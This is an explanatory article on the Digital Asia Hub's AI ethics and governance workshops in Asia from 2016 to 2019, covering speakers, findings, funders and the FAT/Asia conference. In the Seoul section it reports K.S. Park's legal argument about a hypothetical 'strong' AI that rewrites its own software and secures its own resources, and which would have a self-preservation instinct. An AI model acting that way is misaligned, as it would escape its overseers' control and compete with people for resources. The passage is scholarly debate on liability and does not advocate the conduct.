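# Malavika Jayaram's Convenings on AI Ethics and Governance in Asia

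## The first three workshops: Hong Kong, Seoul and Tokyo, 2016 to 2017

Malavika Jayaram is a technology lawyer and the first executive director of the Digital Asia Hub (the Hub), a non-profit think tank in Hong Kong that studies the internet and society. She taught India's first course on information technology and law in 1997 and later worked in London, at the law firm Allen & Overy and as technology counsel at Citigroup. According to her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's research centre on the internet and society, she left legal practice for activism on biometric identifiers, privacy and inequality. She became a fellow of the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, in 2009. She had been a fellow at the Harvard centre for two years when the Hub appointed her.

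The Harvard centre had also incubated the Hub, with other academic, civil society and corporate partners, and the centre's executive director, Urs Gasser, chaired the Hub's board. In the Berkman Klein Center's launch announcement of 26 November 2015, *New Research Hub Launches to Focus on Digital Asia*, the founders promised independent research, knowledge sharing and capacity building. They listed digital rights, open manufacturing and mobile technology among the likely topics, but did not name artificial intelligence (AI).

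A year later the Hub began a series of events called AI in Asia, which ran until 2019 and included a conference on fairness in automated decisions and a book of short fiction. Jayaram later explained the reasons in a session proposal for the Internet Governance Forum (2017), a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. The Hub wanted to know whether people in Asia built AI for different purposes and with different fears, and whether thin legal safeguards there were a competitive advantage or a gap. It also wanted a conversation about ethics before governments wrote the business case for AI into policy. At the session, she said more bluntly that she and her colleagues were bored with old science-fiction dystopias and with a debate that engineers dominated and the humanities barely entered (transcript, Internet Governance Forum, *Artificial Intelligence in Asia*, 2017).

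### Hong Kong, 21 November 2016

The series opened with a day-long workshop at the University of Hong Kong's Shun Hing College. The Digital Asia Hub called it a "framing event" for the region and invited scholars, policymakers, investors, technologists and artists. According to a project outline, *AI for Social Good (DAH/Harvard University)*, the workshop would address big questions, such as which industries AI would change most and what automation would do to jobs in Greater China and South Asia. The outline planned two more focused events to follow.

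Sara M. Watson's *Encounters with Other Intelligences* (2016) is the fullest account of the day. Watson, a technology critic, was the Hub's writer-in-residence and helped to run the workshop. She and Tim Maly, a colleague from her time at the Harvard centre, started the morning with an exercise. Some groups described recent encounters with smart objects and wrote the objects on index cards. Others chose characters from childhood, myth or folklore whose personalities an AI assistant might take on, and wrote those on cards. Then they combined the cards and imagined using the object once the character had "inhabited, or infected perhaps," the machine.

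One young participant, who had worked on music recommendation, ended up with facial recognition and the spirit of Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert known for radical inclusion and communal living. Watson could not help picturing face scanners at the festival itself. People go there to be somebody else for a few days, in costume and sometimes on experimental drugs. A face scan would link whatever they did there to their name and their history at home. She did not think the idea far-fetched, given Silicon Valley's interest in the event. The example is a good one because the scanner would do harm even if it made no mistakes, and greater accuracy would make the harm worse.

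Much of the day's worry was about systems that their own makers cannot explain. Summing up, Gasser said that AI is complex in two ways, because human behaviour is hard to model and the resulting system's output is hard to understand. Watson said this made oversight difficult. Companies keep their systems secret, and even if they opened them, their engineers often could not say how many rounds of pattern recognition had led to a particular judgement. Europeans were then discussing a "right to explanation" for such judgements. As Watson understood the early proposals, an outcome that nobody could explain would not bind the person concerned, which she dismissed as "a feeble shrug". That seems a little harsh, since a company has a reason to build systems it can explain if its unexplained decisions bind no one. But the rule would not help people harmed by an unexplained system that makes no formal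 decision about them, such as one that chooses what they read.

Rahul Batra's talk on machine learning and language processing for Burmese narrowed the discussion to Myanmar. Watson described it in the context of 2016, when mobile phones were spreading fast there and misinformation and hate speech on Facebook had stirred up anti-Muslim feeling and a wave of violence against the Rohingya minority. She saw this as an early sign of a wider problem, in which machine learning arguably helps cause the harm and is also the proposed remedy. Her account gives no technical detail from the talk, but software has to be able to process Burmese before it can find hate speech in it. Nine months after the talk, the Myanmar army began the campaign that drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya into Bangladesh.

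In the afternoon the participants split into groups on applied topics, including intellectual property, governance and creativity. Watson joined the creativity group, which asked whether a system can be called creative when its developers have set all its constraints, and whether anyone could design one to break rules in an interesting way. The group thought that people might still have to judge which outputs were creative, and saw more promise in partnerships between people and machines in the near term. Watson noticed that even this conversation relied on a Western idea of the lone genius, whereas another tradition might start from collaboration and discovery. She concluded that differences of culture and language limit how far anyone can generalise about ethics and values, including the values that engineers try to build into machines. The Hub had started the series to investigate a similar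 question, but Watson offers little evidence for her conclusion. Her one worked example concerns creativity, and she gives no case of an ethical principle that held in one country and failed in another.

Gasser called this a "mindset problem" and thought the arts could help solve it, and the organisers had included them in the programme. The curator Dani Admiss showed speculative works, including Matthieu Cherubini's *Ethical Autonomous Vehicles*, which imagines cars sold with different ethics. The buyer, rather than the manufacturer, then settles the trolley problem of whom to sacrifice when someone must die. In the evening the Hub celebrated its first anniversary at the Hong Kong Maritime Museum with a pop-up show of art made with AI or critical of it. Jayaram said in 2017 that one exhibit dealt with a Hong Kong campaign that had reconstructed litterers' faces from DNA on their rubbish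 to shame them. A computer science professor had kept asking why the agenda included an art show. Jayaram said that after a couple of glasses of wine he told her that he had known everything else in the programme and that this "totally blew my mind".

On 2 December the Hub sent out a special newsletter on AI in Asia. Besides Watson's essay it carried an article by Teck Boon, a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, to which the Digital Asia Hub gave the title *Is Artificial Intelligence a Weapon of Mass Disruption?*

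### Seoul, 16 December 2016

The second workshop, *AI in Asia: Ethics, Safety and Societal Impact*, took place at Korea University. The Hub's web page wrongly dates it to December 2017. It was also separate from the Seoul workshop that the Berkman Klein Center held with the Hub and others in June 2017 (Berkman Klein Center, 2017). The Korean partners gave it an official weight that the Hong Kong workshop had lacked. They were Korea University's Legal Research Institute, the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, the Software Policy & Research Institute, the digital rights group Open Net Korea and the Judicial Policy Research Institute, which belongs to the Supreme Court of Korea. The Judicial Policy Research Institute's president, Moon Hyuk Ho, closed the day.

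Gasser and Jin-Hyung Kim of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute gave the two opening keynotes. The Digital Asia Hub counted five panels after that, on ethics, law, safety, societal impact and transparency, but the programme, Open Net Korea's *AI in Asia* (2016), puts safety and social impact in one session. On the ethics panel, Peter Asaro of the New School in New York spoke about what the field could learn from earlier work on robot ethics, and Yun-Myung Kim of the software institute asked whether AI can learn ethics. On the law panel, Keechang Kim of Korea University spoke about autonomous vehicles. Steve Wilson, an Australian analyst, discussed the limits of algorithms and what they mean for safety, and Toshie Takahashi of Waseda University discussed robots and the Tokyo Olympics planned for 2020. Reuben Binns of Oxford's computer science department spoke about algorithmic transparency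 as a form of public reason, and Chris Olah of Google Research joined by video. For nearly all of these talks, only the title is available.

The exception is a talk on whether robots can have rights and responsibilities, given by K.S. Park, a law professor at Korea University and co-founder of Open Net Korea. Eleven days later he published his argument in Open Net Korea's *Quandary of Holding Robots Responsible* (2016). For machines that people own and direct, such as self-driving cars, he thought the programmers were obviously responsible. The harder case is a "strong" AI that rewrites its own software and finds its own power and resources. Park asked what it would mean to hold such an AI responsible. Civil liability takes away money and criminal liability takes away freedom, so he argued that the law can only hold something responsible if it has something to lose, unlike a rock, which has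 neither. Whether a machine can be held responsible therefore depends on whether it could have rights or interests.

Park then looked for the property that would qualify a machine. He argued that free will does not separate people from animals, because a lion that wakes up wanting a zebra is choosing in much the same way as a person who wakes up wanting coffee. He also ruled out current intelligence, since babies have rights and are no cleverer than many animals. He tentatively settled on an instinct for self-preservation in a world of scarce resources. His example was Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that posted racist and sexist messages on Twitter in 2016. Tay had free electricity and network access whatever it wrote, so it lost nothing by offending people. Park saw that his conclusion was uncomfortable, because a machine that the law could punish would be one that competes with people for resources.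 He wondered why anyone would build such a machine, except perhaps to live on Mars.

Companies are an awkward case for this argument because courts fine them every day, even though they have no instincts. Park could answer that owners and managers feel the loss, whereas a strong AI might have no one behind it. But then the argument depends on the people who stand to lose, and a legislature could make a robot liable by requiring somebody to put up the money.

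At the Internet Governance Forum session a year later, Park and Jayaram each recalled another talk from the day. Park's was entitled "Safety of AI or AI for Safety", which the programme credits to Sung-Bae Cho of Yonsei University. He said its point was that too many people ask whether AI is safe when AI can make other things safer. The talk made Park uneasy because he feared that Asian governments were coming to value AI more for economic growth than for its social uses, in countries where taxes, and therefore welfare spending, are low by European standards. Jayaram remembered a keynote on living with other intelligences. The speaker, whom she did not name, had said that people in the region have always lived with spirits, spirit animals and gods who have personalities, so a machine with a personality does not seem alien to them.

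### Tokyo, 6 and 7 March 2017

Between the Seoul and Tokyo meetings, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published a short video of Jayaram, *The Geographic Opportunities and Challenges of AI*. In it, she complained that people in Asia and elsewhere used "big data", "analytics" and "artificial intelligence" as synonyms. She also warned against treating Asia as one place. She said Korea, Japan, Hong Kong and Singapore would probably cope with AI better than the region's poorer economies, which did not yet understand "what's going to hit them".

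The Tokyo event, *AI for Social Good*, was planned on the largest scale. According to the local announcement, *AI for Social Good (DAH, Berkman Center, Harvard University)* (2017), the first day was a public conference in a hall for 400 at Waseda University, and the second was a meeting for about 40 invited specialists. Both days had simultaneous interpretation. Takahashi was the local organiser. The partners included Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the national communications research institute, NICT, and the telecoms companies NTT and KDDI. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo, who chaired the ethics committee of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, gave the opening keynote. The society had issued its own ethical guidelines a month earlier.

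The agenda that the Digital Asia Hub (2017) posted has four sessions on the public day:

- On AI for social good, the speakers were Bettina Berendt of the University of Leuven, Shinji Nishimoto of NICT, Naomi Inoue of KDDI Research, and Danit Gal, of the Chinese company Tencent and Peking University.
- On government, Ryan Budish of the Berkman Klein Center appeared with Masaki Fukuda, a policy research director at the communications ministry's institute, and Michael Veale of University College London, who worked on machine learning in public services.
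- On health, Katherine Chou and Lily Peng came from Google's machine learning team, Satchit Balsari from Harvard, and Brent Mittelstadt from a project on the ethics of biomedical data at the Oxford Internet Institute.
- On labour, creativity and authorship, Winifred Poster of Washington University and Andres Guadamuz, who teaches intellectual property law at Sussex, shared the stage with the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University.

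This is not a reliable guide to the contents. Another version of the agenda, the Digital Asia Hub's *AI in Asia* (2017), lists the same four people in the opening session under a quite different heading, "Vocabularies, Language and Learning".

The second day looked ahead to 2020, with speakers from Sony, NICT and a Brazilian research institute, among others. It ended with an exercise on what academics should do next, led by Alan Winfield, a roboticist from Bristol, and Amy Johnson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used *Ethically Aligned Design* to provoke discussion. The Global Initiative on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems, started by the IEEE, the international professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, had released the first version of this document in December 2016, as the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence noted. It was a draft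 for public comment, and its chapters, on subjects such as personal data, law and autonomous weapons, set out problems and offered candidate recommendations to designers of such systems. The organisers had its executive summary translated into Japanese. Jayaram later said that they also had a Korean version made, because without translation people were not "even talking about the same things". The Initiative was a partner in the Tokyo event. Jayaram has sat on its executive committee, according to *Malavika Jayaram*, a biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

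The Centre for Internet & Society reported that its employee Udbhav Tiwari gave a two-minute talk on the autonomous weapons section as part of the exercise, but did not say what he argued.

In *AI/Robots*, a short post on her Harvard blog, Takahashi described what organising the symposium had taught her. She wrote that AI is a tool for human aims, that people, not machines, must choose the goal, and that the slogan should change from "AI first" to "Human First". She did not say which speakers had persuaded her.

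Jayaram told the Geneva audience that the picture she would choose to sum up the whole series was one she associated with Tokyo, of a priest conducting a funeral for robot dogs. Sony had stopped supporting its Aibo dogs in 2014, and some owners were so distressed that they sought counselling and held services in temples. She also recalled a Japanese participant saying that his compatriots were comfortable with domestic robots because they did not want immigrants and would rather trust a machine that could speak Japanese and embody their values. Others in the room could not believe he had said it aloud, and Jayaram called it a "Eureka moment". This is one man's remark, retold nine months later, and the reaction in the room is reason enough not to treat it as Japanese opinion. But it shows that using machines to fill gaps in the workforce, which participants repeatedly praised, may also be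 a way of keeping immigrants out.

### The funders and the promised white paper

In the Tokyo agenda, the Digital Asia Hub thanked its local partners for supporting the event and Google APAC, Google's Asia-Pacific arm, for supporting the series. The Hub's later list of supporters, covering 2016 to 2019, adds DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung Political Dialogue Asia, part of a German political foundation. It also includes the two University of Hong Kong bodies that helped with the opening event, the Maritime Museum, the Supreme Court of South Korea, Korea University, Open Net Korea and the start-up investor Zeroth.ai. The Hub gave no amounts and did not separate money from rooms or staff time. DeepMind is not on the list that the Hub published after Hong Kong, so its support may have gone to later events. Google, a leading developer of AI, helped pay for these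 discussions of how to govern AI, and people from Google spoke in both Seoul and Tokyo, but nothing suggests that the company chose the programme.

After each of the first two workshops, the Hub announced that it would release a white paper on AI in Asia once the series was complete. In December 2017, nine months after Tokyo, Jayaram was still speaking of a report "we are going to produce". There is no sign that it was ever published. The publications menu on a December 2022 page of the Hub's site (Digital Asia Hub, 2022) lists four titles, none of them the white paper. *Findings from our AI Workshops* (Jayaram), the Hub's page on the results, refers readers to a video and a report of the Geneva session. That report, *Artificial Intelligence in Asia* (Jayaram, 2017), is eight pages long. One paragraph summarises her presentation of the three workshops, and most of the rest covers what the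 Geneva panel said.

Jayaram's spoken presentation is the nearest thing to a set of findings. She reported less fear in Asia of losing jobs to AI and more readiness to work alongside it. Participants brought hopeful examples, such as diagnosing crop disease from photographs and new kinds of microinsurance for natural disasters, and the organisers "almost had to remind them to be worried" about privacy and security. Participants tended to assume that a lawyer or philosopher somewhere would deal with those problems. Many saw law as a way to steer AI towards good uses as well as to restrain it. Jayaram also said that people missing from the data used to train AI lose out, but that being included may reinforce the prejudice they already face.

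These are Jayaram's impressions as an organiser, and she offered no survey or count to support them. Some fit badly with Watson's account of Hong Kong, where participants seem to have worried without prompting about systems that their makers could not explain. The choice of cities also matters, because Hong Kong, Seoul and Tokyo are all among the places Jayaram herself had identified as best prepared for AI. A relaxed attitude to AI there may owe as much to wealth as to belief in spirits and gods. In Geneva she announced that the next events would include India and Indonesia.

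## The workshops and roundtables of 2017 and 2018, and what they concluded

### Seoul, 23 June 2017

Three months after the Tokyo event, the Hub returned to Seoul, this time as a partner in a workshop led by the Berkman Klein Center. The other partners were KGM Labs, a Korean organisation, and the office-sharing company WeWork. The workshop was the first in the Center's Global AI Dialogue Series, which was part of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund (the AI Fund). The fund also supported a joint initiative of the Center and the MIT Media Lab. Thirty-five people attended by invitation, from governments, companies, civil society and universities in China, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

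The participants met under the Chatham House rule, which let them repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Three rapporteurs wrote a seven-page memo, published in the Berkman Klein Center's *Global AI Dialogue Series*, and credited nearly every opinion to "participants" or "attendees". Readers therefore can't tell whether a point came from an official or a company employee, or how many people held it. The rapporteurs also described the memo as an "internal draft". The Center left out those words when it introduced the memo on its website, but the text still contains errors. The rapporteurs wrote that AI benefits "a small majority of nations", presumably meaning a minority, and that the next workshop, in Turin, would coincide with the G7 meeting at Taormina, which had ended four weeks before the Seoul workshop began.

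The rapporteurs thought inclusion was the most crucial theme. Participants saw a gap opening between people with data about users, knowledge of AI and the ability to judge its effects, and people with none of these. The rapporteurs called this the "AI Divide" and warned that it could lead to unequal treatment of users within and between countries. They illustrated it with a survey that the Chinese technology company Tencent had run among its own staff. The survey received over 3,000 responses and showed a large gap between employees who understood AI and those who did not, even though Tencent had more than a hundred products that used AI. The rapporteurs thought the same inequality existed between technology experts, officials and users.

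The survey is weak support for such a large claim. The rapporteurs gave no questions or percentages, and some people at any big company can be expected to understand its technology better than others. A Tencent accountant who knows nothing about machine learning still earns a salary from it, unlike most of the people whose data the company holds. The "AI Divide" covers both a lack of knowledge and a lack of data or power, and a training course can only help with the first.

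Job losses were among the most frequent topics. Several participants feared that industry's pursuit of efficiency would make workers obsolete, a bigger problem in Asia because of the size of its labour force. Some asked whether companies should slow automation down to give society time to adjust. Jayaram's impression that people in Asia feared job losses less came from the Hub's first three workshops, and the contrast may exist only because different people attended.

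Participants reasoned that whoever has data and capital controls AI. Asia's many internet users produce a great deal of data, but the benefits will stay with small groups unless others also get server farms, electricity and broadband. Participants wanted countries to agree on basic values and laws for collecting, distributing and securing data, and for deciding which data must stay in the country it came from. They described China as a mixed case because its large technology companies share data with research institutions, which speeds up research but also concentrates control in a few hands. Jayaram had named Korea as one of the places best prepared for AI, but its representatives felt they were falling behind. They complained that their country collected too little data and that its companies felt no pressure at home to invest in AI.

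Chinese and Japanese researchers who know English can use American publications, but few American researchers can read Chinese or Japanese, which puts the Americans at a disadvantage. Speakers at the Internet Governance Forum that December made a more familiar complaint, that the dominance of English kept many communities out of debates on internet governance (Saez, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Societies, But What Cost To Social Justice?*). Both can be true, because the dominance of English can benefit an engineer in Osaka who reads it and still exclude a neighbour who does not.

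The memo has less detail on values. The rapporteurs wrote that the values built into a system may fit poorly in another country, and that people there may use it in ways its designers never intended. Their one specific claim is that in some sectors, which they did not name, people in countries like Japan discourage discussion of AI or even treat it as taboo. Only three months earlier, a Japanese ministry had been a partner in a conference on AI in health, government and work. Participants also worried about transparency, both in algorithms and in the data and financial incentives that shape a system. If nobody knows what those data or incentives were, it will be hard to decide later who is liable for the harm the system does. They saw law as an urgent remedy but mentioned no particular regulation.

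The participants' practical suggestions were a global repository of AI research or a network of institutions, shared methods and measures, short courses for executives and officials, free online courses for everyone else, and more workshops like this one. These would all spread knowledge, but none would redistribute the data, capital or computing power that the participants had said decide who controls AI. The host was a university research centre, and these are all things that such a centre knows how to do.

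### The call for a global forum

The participants agreed that the world needed a framework or governing body for AI to foster dialogue across borders. This was a modest request for a forum rather than a regulator, and a similar forum now exists. The United Nations held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). All 193 member states could take part alongside companies, researchers and civil society, and "bridging the AI divide" was one of four themes. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the forum does not yet have a mandate for a third. Nothing suggests that the Seoul workshop influenced it.

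The UN's scientific panel on AI, which reported to the Geneva session, attributed the divide to unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access to it. By its figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries, including Japan, South Korea and India, share the remaining tenth. This is much better evidence of a divide than the Tencent survey, and it concerns the part of the divide that online courses cannot fix. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments nevertheless ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the session, while most other groups ranked safety first.

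Jayaram was due to speak in New Delhi on 17 February 2026 about how a forum open to every state can still leave out the people AI affects. The Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi organised the meeting for the week of India's AI summit. The Global Network Initiative's draft agenda, *Reinforcements & Learning* (2026), lists her on the opening panel, which was to discuss how groups outside government could move from being consulted to helping set agendas and make decisions. It also lists Elonnai Hickok and J. Carlos Lara, who spoke at the Hub's roundtables in 2017.

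### Hong Kong and Geneva, September and December 2017

The first of those roundtables, on AI and trust, was an official side event at the privacy commissioners' annual international conference, held in Hong Kong in September 2017. The Digital Asia Hub's event page gives the date as 27 September 2018, but its archive lists the event under September 2017, the month of the conference.

The Hub's premise was that entrepreneurs in Asia and Latin America were building AI for local problems while privacy experts were only starting to think about what machine learning does with personal data. Lara came from Derechos Digitales, a Chilean digital rights group, and Carlos Affonso Souza from a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro. The participants also included Tatsuya Kurosaka of Keio University, Frederike Kaltheuner of the campaign group Privacy International, Suresh Venkatasubramanian of the University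 of Utah, Toshiki Yano of Google in Japan, Gal, Gasser, Veale and Jayaram. They were to discuss what stops people trusting governments, companies and one another, and what might help. Jayaram had promised to share insights from the event in Geneva, but she said only that it had produced "lots of really interesting ways" of thinking about trust.

The Hub held two roundtables at the Internet Governance Forum in Geneva that December. The keynote speaker at the one on AI and governance, according to the Hub, was J. Nathan Matias, a Princeton researcher who runs large experiments on online behaviour. His abstract was about using machine learning to police terrorism, copyright and intimate images shared without consent. He wrote that automated enforcement has a history of excluding people and chilling protected speech, and may increase the behaviour it is supposed to reduce. He proposed testing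 its social effects.

At the other, a session on 20 December, Jayaram presented the findings of the first three workshops to 50 or 60 people. In the description she submitted beforehand to the Internet Governance Forum (2017), she wrote that ideas of what progress means are "heavily contested, and context-specific". She argued that technologies made in Silicon Valley tend to reach the rest of the world "fully-formed", with little room for anyone else's interests, and she did not want that to happen with AI. She also warned that in Asia commerce can override dignity, autonomy and "inalienable human rights by stealth".

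These two claims are hard to reconcile, because if progress depends on context, a minister can reply that in his country's context growth comes first. Jac sm Kee, a Malaysian who ran the women's rights programme at the Association for Progressive Communications, told the session that this already happens in Malaysia, where she said economic development is shorthand for "let's not talk about human rights". Jayaram's argument works better if it refers to the context of the people affected, whatever their government says on their behalf, but she did not explain how anyone would find out what those people want.

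Near the end of the session, a participant from Pakistan proposed that leading economies run pilot AI projects in developing countries such as his own. Jayaram favoured pilots and thought many biometric schemes would have been much better had they been piloted. But she said companies and governments often run pilots in "low rights" countries precisely because no data protection law gets in the way. She wanted laws and policies to accompany the pilots and hoped the pilots would prompt reform, according to the Internet Governance Forum transcript.

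The other speakers gave examples of how much the value of the same technology can vary from place to place. Gal described Chinese toy robots that talk to children, teach them English and let working parents keep an eye on them. She thought Chinese parents, who had read stories of carers abusing children, would find the robots utopian, while Westerners would find them dystopian. Vidushi Marda, then at the free-expression group Article 19, said that Western debates about data focus on misuse, while many Indians ask to join Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, because being counted gives them a claim on the state. Hickok, then at the Centre for Internet and Society, reported that Indian health start-ups had trouble getting local medical data. They built prototypes with American or British data, showed them to hospitals to gain access to Indian records, and then had to retrain the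 systems for Indian patients.

Kee's account makes it hard to turn this into a contrast between Asia and the West. She said data can fail people in three ways: by leaving them out, by marking them as deviant and so drawing too much attention to them, or by describing them wrongly. Malaysian identity cards record a person's race and gender, and she said that holders could not change them. A poor villager in India may badly want to be in a government database because being visible can bring food or money, while a trans person in Malaysia would rather get out of one because it may bring harassment.

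Marda was also sceptical of transparency as a solution. Citizens can demand an explanation from the state, but companies do not owe them the same explanation. With machine learning, the algorithm also reveals little without the data. She preferred what she called scrutability, which means designing a system from the start so that people can examine it. The standard would be higher in a court than in less serious settings. She also suggested norms against using certain characteristics as inputs. A woman in the audience objected that software for finding violent extremists may look for the same traits that such norms would protect, and that governments often leave this work to companies with fewer duties to the public. The session ran out of time before anyone answered her properly.

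K.S. Park's remedy for inequality was "data socialism", which he explained more fully three weeks later in Open Net Korea's *We Need Data Socialism* (2018). He argued that AI, as software, is easy to copy, but its intelligence comes from the data it learns from, so the way to share the benefits of AI is to share the data. Companies and government agencies often cite data protection law as a reason to keep data to themselves. Park therefore wanted the law to exempt whole categories, such as publicly available data and court decisions. He opposed deciding case by case because people who are unsure whether they may use something tend not to use it.

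Park was right that data mattered, but he left out computing power. If everyone may use the same public data, the companies with the most computers will get the most from it, and the UN panel's figures show how few countries have that much computing power. He was more persuasive about court records, which citizens need to check on judges even if they never train an AI. His optimism about welfare is also doubtful. Low taxes had worried him in Geneva, but in the later article he welcomed them because they left room for more welfare. That room existed in both cases, and it is unclear whether voters and governments will use it.

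That afternoon Jayaram spoke at another session, on equity and social justice, which other organisations had arranged. Mishi Choudhary of India's Software Freedom Law Centre complained that "innovation trumps everything" and that governments in a hurry forget democratic values. Saez reported that Jayaram agreed that this was happening, because many countries hope to use AI to skip stages of development. According to Digital Watch's *Making artificial intelligence work for equity and social justice* (2017), she asked people to be more specific about which social problems AI can solve, and about what it might take away as well as add. She also said that the burden of adapting should not fall on people who are already marginalised. This last point is useful because anyone can apply it to a particular project by asking who will have to change their life to suit it.

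### The Asia Pacific-US workshop in Hong Kong

By then the Berkman Klein Center was working on how to measure the effects of AI. The center says it held a workshop on the subject in Beijing on 2 December 2017 with Tsinghua University and the MIT Media Lab. The Digital Asia Hub was not named as a host, but it co-organised the Asia Pacific-US AI Workshop in Hong Kong, where measurement was again a main topic. A United Nations University institute on computing and society and a science policy institute at Tsinghua collaborated on the Hong Kong workshop. The Hub announced the results on 9 May 2018 but did not say when the workshop took place.

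There were again 35 participants, most of them from Asia-Pacific countries and the United States. They worked on three subjects: indices that track AI, including one for China; ways of measuring its social impact; and how to establish or restore trust in digital services. The Berkman Klein Center published five takeaways:

- To show how AI affects society, researchers must shift from market metrics to impact metrics.
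- Some lessons from earlier technologies apply, but people increasingly recognise that AI is fundamentally different.
- Users, industry and government share responsibility for reducing the risks.
- Discussion of trust and ethics in AI should stay connected to the same discussion in other technical fields.
- Although nobody agrees on the best way forward, everyone should keep trying and revising measures to strengthen trust and ethics.

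The first is the most substantial. One of the Geneva panellists, Jake Lucchi of Google, had described his company's work with Indian researchers on software that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that causes blindness if doctors do not catch it early. A market metric for such software would be the number of clinics that buy it, or the money invested in the companies that make it. An impact metric would be the number of patients whose sight it saves, and whether they include people who had never been able to see an eye doctor. The software could sell well and clinics could screen thousands of people with it, but patients who could not afford treatment would still go blind.

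Market figures also make it easy to rank countries. In Geneva, Jayaram had mentioned press reports that China had overtaken the United States in AI patents, and Gal had objected to the accompanying talk of an "arms race" because it makes people think that one country must lose. A count of patients who kept their sight does not encourage that idea. But impact is slower and more expensive to measure, since researchers have to know what would have happened without the software. Someone also has to choose which effects to count, which again raises Jayaram's question about who defines progress. Norbert Bollow of the JustNet Coalition, a speaker at the equity session in Geneva, had warned that AI systems cannot optimise social good because nobody can quantify it. The same difficulty applies to measuring impact on social good as a whole, but eyesight is one part of it that doctors measure every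 day.

The second and fourth takeaways, which seem to conflict, are compatible if AI works differently, by learning rules that nobody wrote, but raises older questions of consent and liability. The third is harder to accept because users have the least information of the three groups, as the participants in Seoul had pointed out a year earlier, and many cannot refuse a system that their government or employer has adopted. It also gives users part of the burden that Jayaram had wanted to keep away from the most marginalised.

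The advice to keep trying things is sensible when nobody knows what works, provided that someone checks the results, as Matias had proposed. The people governments and companies experiment on also need some protection if an experiment goes wrong, and in the "low rights" countries Jayaram had described, they may have none.

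## The FAT/Asia conference in Hong Kong, January 2019

In January 2019 the Hub held its own academic conference, FAT/Asia. FAT stands for fairness, accountability and transparency, the name of a research community of computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists who study automated decision-making, such as software that advises courts on whom to release on bail. The community formed around a series of machine learning workshops, FAT/ML, and added a broader yearly conference, FAT*, in 2018. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, was due to host FAT* for the first time at the end of January 2019, in Atlanta, according to Biometric Update's *ACM to host conference on algorithmic fairness, accountability, and transparency*.

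In its call for abstracts, the Digital Asia Hub said it wanted to bring some of the community's seminal papers to Asia and encourage researchers in different regions to work together. Later evidence suggests that it had spotted a real gap. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) looked at the 138 papers from the ACM conferences of 2019 and 2020 and found that only a handful mentioned a country outside the West. Only one, Vidushi Marda's paper on predictive policing in New Delhi, dealt with such a country in depth. Marda had spoken at the Hub's Geneva session in 2017 and was first on the list of submissions in Hong Kong.

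The Digital Asia Hub asked for abstracts of up to 750 words and offered some travel scholarships. It was particularly interested in work by Asian scholars or on Asian issues, and in subjects such as welfare, policing and marginalised communities. One talk was about mapping electricity grids in Nigeria and Zambia as well as Pakistan, and another paper drew its main examples from American courts, so the Hub slightly overstated the regional focus when it later described the conference as having "an exclusive focus on developments and research from the region".

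The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, paid for the event with grants. The Hub did not say how large the grants were. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung wrote that researchers would explore the issues "with computationally rigorous methods", but only a few of the talks fit that description. Most of the speakers came from law, policy or the social sciences.

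### The programme

Digital Asia Hub's *FAT/Asia Program* (2018) lists eleven submissions in three sessions on 11 and 12 January. The venue was Shun Hing College at the University of Hong Kong, where the AI in Asia series had begun. Urs Gasser was to moderate an opening panel with Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the Utah computer scientist from the Hub's roundtable on trust, and speakers from Harvard, Taiwan and Open Net Korea. Momin Malik of the Berkman Klein Center was scheduled to spend an hour teaching machine learning to social scientists. The program also included a session on how artists imagine algorithms.

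The call had advertised a "Greatest Hits" track of established papers, but no session in the programme has that name. The closest match is a paper that Venkatasubramanian wrote with four American colleagues, but it was too new to be established, since its official presentation in Atlanta was more than two weeks away.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, gave the first keynote. Only its title, "Nutritious vs Delicious", survives. Payal Arora of Erasmus University Rotterdam gave the second, on digital activism under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The university's *Dr. Payal Arora gives Keynote for the Fairness, Accountability,Transparency (FAT) Asia Forum* confirms that she spoke, but it mostly repeats the Hub's call for abstracts and does not mention her argument.

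Several submissions are also known only by title, including ones on AI accountability in Japan, electronic waste, and sentiment analysis in criminal investigations. Others can be traced through papers the speakers published.

### The limits of data and of abstraction

In her 2018 paper, Marda argued that Indian policymakers were promoting AI for economic growth and social good while leaving its limitations and risks for later. She wanted them to consider what the technology cannot do while they were still writing the policy, and to let the resulting social and ethical concerns shape the policy's aims. She proposed doing this by going through the data, model and application stages of a machine-learning project in turn.

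Sambasivan and colleagues later interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who worked with marginalised Indians, and collected cases that show what each stage can involve. For the data stage, interviewees described phone apps that score how safe neighbourhoods are, with women in mind. The apps rely on reports from users, who were largely middle-class and tended to report that slums, Muslim areas and the areas of Dalits, whom the caste system ranks lowest, were unsafe. Their reports could lead to heavier policing in those areas.

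One example at the model stage was lending apps that judged people without a credit history by how they used their phones. Popular apps treated calling one's parents daily and storing more than 58 contacts as signs of good credit. Indian women often borrow phones, so a woman could fail this test however reliably she repaid her debts. At the application stage, one interviewee said that when a central computer stops a community's welfare payments, people do not know what went wrong or whom to ask. Better data would not help them much, but a policy written beforehand could have required an office where they could complain, which is a good argument for Marda's approach.

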